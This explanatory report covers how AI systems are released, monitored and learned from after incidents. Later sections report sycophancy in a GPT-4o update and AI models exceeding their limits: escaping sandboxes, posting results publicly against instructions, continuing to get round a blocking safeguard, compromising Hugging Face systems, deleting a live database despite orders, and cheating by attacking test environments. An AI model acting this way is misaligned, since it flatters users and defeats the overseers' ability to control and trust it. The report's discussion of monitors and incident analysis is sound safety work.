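OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favor those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal,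 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the update offline on prepared questions, ran safety tests, had experienced staff try the model, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

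Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

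The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of clicks. People who enjoy flattery may give it a thumbs-up, so a more sycophantic model can score better. In terms of the earlier calculation, recognition was close to zero, and some failures probably counted as successes. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

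The length of the test may also have mattered. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, a day after it began. OpenAI then watched usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

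Most of this monitoring took place after everyone had the update. If OpenAI had stopped at 10% over the weekend, far fewer people would have received it, but complaints might have taken longer to accumulate.

Sycophancy in general was a known unknown. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but nobody had measured how common it was in this update. The testers' impression that something was wrong was an unknown known, because people inside the company had noticed the problem and OpenAI launched the update anyway. The combined effect of the training changes may have been an unknown unknown, since each change had looked helpful on its own.

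The testers sensed a problem but did not identify it, and OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that number, nobody can tell how reliable such doubts are. Still, doubts from experienced testers can justify a few more days of investigation, even if they cannot justify cancelling a release.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to improve its other offline tests and A/B tests. It also planned to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes to add an "alpha" stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers who explain what bothers them should help OpenAI recognize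 problems, but they may not resemble the people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice. OpenAI said this use had grown over the previous year and had not been a primary focus.

### Restricted releases, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use staged release to limit deliberate misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but released only the smallest of its four versions because people might use the largest to produce spam or disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Each stage released a more capable model instead of giving the same model to more users. Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI had no way to roll one back. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before the final release, but people rarely recognise machine-written spam as the work of a particular model.

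In 2026, OpenAI used a different kind of restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which it runs on its own servers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra with safeguards and let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. It would then expand access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September.

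Before release, OpenAI required protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Once the model is in use, monitoring software checks its reasoning and actions and can automatically stop a single task, so OpenAI doesn't have to withdraw the model from everyone to do so.

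OpenAI is much less specific about when it will widen access to the advanced abilities. It says it will keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions and will expand access through programmes like Daybreak. *Path to Astra* gives no maximum failure rate, minimum number of uses or trial length as a condition for wider access.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon followed a similar pattern. Its staff used the model internally, and vetted cybersecurity defenders were the first outsiders to receive it. Google planned to use their feedback to refine its safeguards and to widen access "as soon as possible", according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google opened the model to paying customers two weeks after the announcement, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers,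 businesses, and paid users*. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the first stage ended because it had met a standard or because enough time had passed.

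## Monitoring a system in use

Once every user has the new model, the team has no comparison group and has to find failures by monitoring, which means collecting and examining signals from the system in use. The most useful signal is the true outcome, such as a radiologist's final report, because the team can compare it with the model's answer. When outcomes arrive late or never, the team needs substitutes, and several of these can only measure failures that someone has already listed.

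### When the true outcome arrives

Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient has developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so they can check a model that predicts it. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released such a model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests suggested that the model would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not in 76% to 83% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

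An external validation in 2021 drew wide attention to much weaker results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and found 65%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

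*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its apparent performance may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection. Epic had also scored it against labels that did not follow clinical criteria. Hospitals often install such tools without testing them on their own patients, so nobody checked the outcomes in their records that would have exposed the problem.

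In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. After the new version began sending alerts, the old one kept running without sending them, so both scored the same patients. The new version ranked patients correctly in 82% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the health system, and the old one in 65% to 84%. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

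Even the new version produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where about 1.8% of visits involved sepsis. Among 10,000 such visits, it would flag about 108 of the 180 patients with sepsis and nearly 400 of the others. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

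Outcome data also have gaps. The study left out 10% to 30% of each site's sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against using the scores. An alert can also affect whether a case counts as sepsis, because the study's definition requires that doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. This could favour the new version, whose alerts doctors saw. But sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

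Tracking outcomes measures a failure the team has already listed, in this case missed sepsis. If the figure worsens, the team knows that something has gone wrong but not what. To find a new failure mode, someone has to read the missed cases and notice what they have in common.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

If a bank waits a year to see whether borrowers repay, this month's accuracy figure describes loans that the model approved a year ago. Defaults are also overrepresented among the first outcomes to arrive, because a borrower can default within weeks but needs the whole term to repay. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

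*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing outcome data among the main barriers to monitoring. It quotes a paper by Dolin and colleagues that describes true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

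A team always has the model's inputs, so it can test whether they still resemble the earlier ones. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one measurement, such as patients' age, let *F*(*x*) be the share of patients aged *x* or younger. The test finds the age at which the old and new shares differ most:

*D* = max_x |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|.

With *n* old inputs and *m* new ones, *D* is larger than

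1.36 · √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

only about 5% of the time if nothing has changed.

In the invented hospital, suppose that 1% of 2,000 films from before launch show patients under 18. In the week after the children's clinic joins, 8% of 2,100 films do. These shares differ by 7 percentage points, so *D* is at least 0.07. This exceeds the threshold of 1.36 · √(1/2,000 + 1/2,100), or about 0.042, so the test raises an alarm.

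The alarm shows that the patients have changed, but the model may be accurate on children's films. A radiologist has to check some of them to find out. With enough data, the test also detects differences too small to matter. If each group contains a million inputs, the threshold falls to 0.002, so a shift of a quarter of a percentage point would trigger the alarm.

Testing many measurements adds false alarms. If a team tests 50 unrelated measurements at the 5% level, it has a 92% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Testing each measurement at the 0.1% level (5% divided by 50) lowers that chance to about 5% but makes each test less sensitive. Teams can also ignore changes below a minimum size.

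The test can also miss a harmful change. If the clinic sends only 40 of the week's 2,100 films, the share of children rises by about two percentage points. That is well below the threshold of 4.2, so the test raises no alarm even if the model misreads all 40.

A drift test can detect a change that nobody expected, but only in a measurement that someone chose to track. The software update that trimmed the hospital's films would show immediately in a test of film height but not in a test of patients' ages, and the engineer thought of checking height only after she had found the fault.

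### Estimating accuracy without labels

A team can go a step further and estimate how much a change in the inputs has affected accuracy. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. Suppose a calibrated model processes 1,000 films, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 70%. Its expected accuracy is

(800 · 0.95 + 200 · 0.70)/1,000 = 90%.

If the next 1,000 films split 600 to 400, the estimate falls to 85%, and the team has a warning before any radiologist's report arrives.

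An accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence depends on the model staying calibrated on new inputs. If users start uploading photos of white dogs and the model labels them as cats with 98% confidence, the estimated accuracy may rise while the true accuracy falls.

Another method reweights earlier test results. If a model was right on 92% of adults' films and 75% of children's, and children now make up 8% of patients, its expected accuracy is 0.92 · 92% + 0.08 · 75%, or about 90.6%. This assumes that accuracy within each group has not changed, and it needs labelled examples from every group. Both methods therefore estimate how much known weaknesses lower accuracy, but they can't reveal a failure mode that the earlier tests did not contain.

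### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Drift tests compare batches of inputs, whereas outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, scores each input separately. In one common version, software converts each training image and each new image into a list of numbers, then measures how far the new image is from the nearest training images. The team might flag any film farther away than 99% of ordinary films, which would be about three a day at the hospital under normal conditions.

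These films are worth watching because a viewer may recognise a problem that nobody had listed. But detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) points out that a vision system can miss a pedestrian without giving any warning, and that outlier detection does not directly predict such failures.

Many detectors use numbers from inside the model they monitor, so they can miss inputs that the model gets wrong. If a model has learned to distinguish animals mainly by colour, its internal numbers for a white dog may closely match those for a white cat. The model may then mislabel the dog without the detector flagging the picture as unusual.

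### Failures that leave the inputs looking normal

Some failures begin without any obvious change in the inputs. For example, a fraud model may start to miss fraudulent purchases when criminals learn to make them look like ordinary ones.

In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study a related problem in machines that record several sensor readings over time. They define unknown unknowns as situations that arise in use, were absent from development and testing, and change how the system works without making its data abnormal. This is narrower than the sense based on a team's knowledge, because it excludes unforeseen situations that do make the data abnormal.

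A fault can change the relationship between two measurements while each stays within its usual range. When an insulin pump is partly blocked, for example, the pump's speed and the patient's blood sugar may both look normal, but blood sugar falls less after each dose. Comparing each reading only with its own past values would miss the fault.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks to test detectors on such faults, which they call unknown unknowns. The training data include ordinary anomalies, which shift the data, but no unknown unknowns. The test data include both. According to Papernotes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a third-party summary of the paper, six benchmarks are synthetic and two use real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and one of epileptic seizures.

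Banerjee and Gupta also found that earlier detectors owed many of their good results to two flaws in how researchers score them. One is point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for an entire fault if it flags any moment of it. Suppose a fault lasts 100 seconds, and a detector raises 100 one-second alarms, only one of them during the fault. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 1%. Point adjustment counts the single hit as 100 hits, which raises the precision to 100/199, or about 50%. The other flaw is setting the alarm threshold with labeled test data, which a team would not have in advance.

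Simple methods that learn nothing matched or beat the trained detectors when both flaws were present. The existing detectors did much worse on the eight benchmarks without those flaws.

Banerjee and Gupta's own method, SPIE-AD, looks for changes in the equations that describe the system. Papernotes explains the steps. The software cuts the sensor record into short windows and finds a small set of coefficients ω for which

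d*X*/d*t* = *f*(*X*, ω, *t*)

reproduces the readings *X* in each window. From normal windows, it works out how much the coefficients usually vary. It raises an alarm when those from a new window fall outside that range, so it needs no examples of faults.

SPIE-AD outperformed the other methods by varying margins on all eight benchmarks and on six other real-world datasets. On the real drug-delivery recordings, Papernotes reports an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of faults found) of 70 for SPIE-AD and 57.9 for the next-best method.

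The data in these benchmarks change only in how the readings depend on each other over time. SPIE-AD detects this change, which tests of individual values miss. The method also needs a system that fairly simple equations can describe. Such equations may exist for a pump or an aircraft, but nobody has them for a chatbot's conversations.

### Human review and complaints

A person who reads the model's outputs can notice a failure that no automatic test covers. If the team picks the outputs at random, the review also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. For instance, six errors in 200 outputs suggest a rate of 3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%. A space for comments on the review form lets reviewers describe new kinds of error, which they can't do if they can only tick boxes for listed ones.

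Random review finds rare failures slowly and becomes more expensive as use grows. A participant in one of the NIST workshops asked how to combine human review with language models that judge outputs automatically. These automatic judges can read far more outputs than people can, but they need instructions about what to look for and may have the same weaknesses as the model they judge.

Users see every output, so their complaints can reveal failures too rare to appear in a random sample, but they do not measure how common a failure is. Participants in the workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. Users also cannot report errors they have not recognised.

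Complaints about a small fault can go unnoticed among ordinary ones. Suppose an online assistant answers a million questions a day and receives about 1,000 complaints, a number that typically varies by about 30 through chance alone. If a fault spoils 0.8% of answers and one in 200 affected users complains, it adds 40 complaints, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of answers, it adds 800, a clear increase. Reading the complaints may reveal the fault sooner than counting them, because 40 people describing the same strange symptom stand out even when the total does not.

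### Grouping conversations to find unlisted uses

Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, and users may not want company staff to read theirs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to find patterns in conversations without people reading them.

First, a language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and uses these lists to group the summaries into clusters. A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map and colour by features such as how often Claude refused.

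Analysts can find uses of a system that they did not specify in advance. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. This kind of coordinated misuse may not be visible in any single conversation. The company also runs Clio when it launches new capabilities and before major world events, when unexpected uses are more likely.

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can recover topics, but the test did not measure how often Clio finds a failure nobody expected.

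Clio is better suited to finding new uses than new errors. If Claude gives a wrong dose in answer to a common medical question, Clio groups the conversation with thousands of others about medicine, and the conversation's summary may leave out the mistake. A new use is still a good place to look for unknown failures, since earlier tests probably did not cover it.

Privacy protection also limits what Clio can find. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. With that threshold, a use would have to occur in at least one in 2,000 conversations to form its own cluster in a run of 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times, so Clio would either discard it or merge it into a larger cluster.

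Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA*, a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges the privacy protection. Raising the minimum cluster size could make the summaries safer but would also hide more of the rare uses.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and hardware settings that run the models. Users were still asking the same kinds of questions, so a drift test on their messages would not have detected the faults.

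| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 for 0.8% of requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September; all platforms covered by 18 September |
| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
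| A code change exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the options | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The first fault reached more people than one would expect from the 0.8% figure. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users received bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

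Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the reports were frequent and persistent enough for the company to open an investigation. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect the rise with the change.

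Before releases, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers check answers by hand, and used small canary groups, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Noise can easily hide a small fault. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly and one on the wrong server answers 60%. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, well within the typical chance variation of about 1.3 points. If 16% are affected, it falls by 3.2 points, which the team might notice, provided that the test questions reach the same servers as users' questions.

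Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Without the bad answers, they struggled to reproduce the faults. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause.

The compiler bug was especially hard to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable word occasionally went missing and added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and deleted the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. The hospital's engineers in the invented example made a similar mistake when they deleted the check on film height.

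Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, so it can now measure a failure it had not anticipated. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It still asks for users' reports, which it credits with helping to isolate the faults.

### What practitioners say is missing

For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from companies, universities and government. They sort monitoring into six categories. Each has its own difficulties:

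| Category | Question | Examples of what is missing or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | True labels, performance baselines, ways to detect drift |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Complete logs from systems spread over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time |
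| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Ways to detect deceptive behaviour by a model |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit, and records of harm spread over many people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a human-factors failure, since the servers worked normally and many users liked the answers.

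Other complaints applied to every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring, and some said it was unclear what to measure or what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. They also mentioned cost, a shortage of experts and weak incentives to report incidents. A company that builds on another firm's model may not be able to inspect it, and the model's developer may not know how the company uses it. The report collects opinions and does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it.

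The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment and use the findings in their risk management, as Gauci (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Gauci argues that many of the methods needed for this monitoring do not yet exist, and he calls for common standards and clearer guidance from regulators.

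## How an incident becomes a known failure mode

An incident is a single event in which a system in use caused harm or nearly did. For a team to learn a failure mode from it, someone has to notice the event and report it. Engineers then reproduce it, describe it as a kind of failure instead of a one-off, propose a cause, write a test and make a fix. They keep the test in case the failure returns. If the work stops partway, the team has only an incident that a few people saw.

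OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) follows one internal model through most of these steps. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry two months earlier. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that isolates a program from other systems, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox.

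In one case, the model was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it published them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, under monitoring, so OpenAI could pause access while it worked on the issue.

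The pause could not undo the effects of the public post. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

### Noticing an event and reporting it

Automatic monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also notes that mature high-risk industries systematically collect data on near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this.

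The law does little to fill that gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some events that precede harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

People may also see a warning and do nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem had been an unknown known for weeks, because OpenAI teams had observed misaligned activity by agents in late May and failed to raise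 the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also dates the first signs to weeks before the breach.

Research on other organisations suggests why people let such signs pass. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space project about as highly when the project had escaped failure by luck as when it had simply succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar effect that developed more gradually. Engineers had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to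 accept, until the seals failed in 1986 and the crew died.

### Reproducing the event

Engineers can examine an incident more closely if they can reproduce it. With a language model, they may fail to reproduce it even when the report is accurate. OpenAI warns that when it replayed its own incidents, the model would not necessarily attempt the same action every time, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the original setting.

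Suppose a model takes an unwanted action in 5% of runs. If an engineer replays the task ten times, there is a 60% chance that the action never appears, and the engineer might reasonably conclude that the report was mistaken. The engineer would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. When each run lasts days, few teams will pay for that many.

Good records make investigations less dependent on luck. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators need to know, including the agent's actions, any changes to its task or permissions, and the approvals people gave. They add that current agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

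Agents that respond to an incident may also alter the evidence of its cause. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that companies will let agents respond first when a service breaks, and that some agents will make the fault worse before a person gets involved. That person would then have to separate the original fault from the effects of the agents' actions.

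### Describing a kind of failure

Suppose that a company tells its office agent to delete documents that nobody has opened for two years. The agent deletes 40 contracts whose "last opened" field is blank. Engineers could record the incident in at least three ways:

| Description | Test it suggests | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes contracts that have no "last opened" date | The same folder and the same instruction | The agent passes after a small fix, and a month later cancels room bookings that have no date |
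| When information that an instruction depends on is missing, the agent assumes the condition holds and acts without asking | Blank fields in several kinds of record, each paired with the same task with the field filled in | The team learns how far the problem extends |
| The agent is careless with company data | None that two engineers would score the same way | Nobody can tell whether a fix has worked |

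To test the middle description, the team writes 40 tasks with a blank field, ten each for contracts, bookings, invoices and user accounts, and 40 matching tasks with the field filled in. The agent acts wrongly in 14 of the tasks with a blank field and in one of the tasks with the field filled in, so the blank field seems to matter. The team would have had to drop this explanation if the two numbers had been similar, but nobody could disprove the description "careless with company data" in this way.

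An engineer then adds an instruction never to delete undated contracts. Errors on contracts fall from four in ten to none, but the agent still gets 10 of the other 30 tasks wrong. If the team had used a test based on the narrow description, it would have seen only the improvement on contracts and closed the incident. Even that improvement is uncertain, since ten runs without an error are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

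How broadly to define a failure mode depends on its cause, which the team doesn't yet know when it first records the incident. Engineers guess the cause, test the guess on new cases and redraw the category. The guesses are often wrong. When the ProbeAgent study tested explanations of single failures on sibling tasks, about half of the explanations with enough sibling tasks never recurred.

A whole field can draw its categories too narrowly. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. One agent reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The paper also examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants an instruction in material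 that the agent reads. An agent could pass every test and still delete the database. This isn't a flaw in InjecAgent, because its designers set out to study such attacks.

Lists of categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification based on the technology of a few years ago. The registry was begun much more recently, but it still has 113 records whose trigger fits none of its named families.

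### Cause, test and fix at OpenAI

OpenAI changed both its model and its description of the problem. Many of its safeguards judged one action at a time and blocked forbidden ones. In the incidents, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The new description covers any sequence that leads towards such a result, whatever its individual steps.

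OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model further. The company had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and says that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to look.
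- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that staff judged all the missed ones low in severity. It also says that progress on the evaluations built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since limited access resumed.

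OpenAI gives no figures for any of these improvements. Without the number of replays, readers can't work out how high the remaining failure rate might be. For example, twenty replays without a serious miss would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The weeks of clean use have the same problem, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did nothing. A reviewer who rates that event by its result will call it minor, much as participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment gave credit to the lucky manager.

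### Do incident-derived tests treat only the symptoms?

The most detailed objection came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, and he thought all four changes were worthwhile. But he argued that they didn't fix the central problem, that the model prioritizes completing its task over following its instructions and doing what the user obviously wants. He wrote that a company that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", but that learning from deployment can work if the company uses each incident to find the underlying problem.

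Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting explains much, and it seems to fit only one of OpenAI's two main examples well. The model that published its results had conflicting instructions, because the public contest told participants to post their work openly. A model that lost track of its user's wishes might well have followed the contest's rules. But the model that sought private solutions wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was getting round the safeguard, so it isn't clear that better memory would have stopped it. The two incidents may be different failure modes that need different fixes.

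He also says OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier monitoring caught the behaviour only after the fact, or how the new system will catch behaviour nobody has anticipated. He worries that observers have become "numb", now expect models to misbehave, and respond only when the misbehaviour gets in the way of a planned release.

Others want to examine the company, not just the model. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that three episodes, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack, share a common cause in how OpenAI works. Commenters disagree about how much the record proves. One thinks OpenAI's alignment is probably somewhat worse than Anthropic's, but points out that OpenAI has the most users and press attention, so its rare failures are more likely to come to light.

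OpenAI argues that test conditions never perfectly match those in use, so no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. By starting with a small, monitored group, the company found the gaps while it could still pause, and it turned them into tests before widening access. OpenAI also uses a monitor alongside the retraining. The monitor checks for attempts to get round any restriction, so it might catch a variant that the new evaluations do not contain. Mowshowitz accepts this kind of control as one layer of defence, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep getting better at evading it.

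Measurement could settle much of the disagreement. One useful measure is how often the model attempts to bypass a restriction, including attempts that monitors block. If attempts become rare, training has changed the model's tendency, but if they stay common and only the number of successes falls, the improvement comes from monitors blocking them.

OpenAI could also set aside some kinds of incident and keep them from the people who retrain the model. Suppose the model tries to get around restrictions in 10% of runs, both on the kinds of task the trainers have seen and on the kinds they have not. If retraining lowers those rates to 1% and 2%, the fix has generalised, but if it lowers them to 1% and 9%, the model has only learned to avoid particular mistakes. This test works only if the trainers do not see the incidents that were set aside. One of the commenters wants outsiders to confirm a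 similar separation at Anthropic, namely that it does not train its models against its own alignment tests.

A third approach is to follow incidents over time. According to the newsletter readsfast (2026), any single warning is little cause for alarm, but if incidents become more common, patching either isn't working or isn't happening. Comparing periods requires a rate, such as attempts per thousand hours of work, because the number of incidents will rise with use even if the models stay the same.

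The evidence so far is mixed. CyberScoop reports that a model trained to be "highly persistent and diligent" was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI does not say it was the model from its July account. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

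These events fit Mowshowitz's expectation that more capable models will keep finding new ways out. They do not measure how well OpenAI's fix works, because they may involve other models, and the models in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards. The best evidence to the contrary is OpenAI's pre-release test, in which GPT-6 Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, never tried to cheat. The test rightly counts attempts, but it would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew that OpenAI had not trained Astra on similar tasks.

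### Keeping the test

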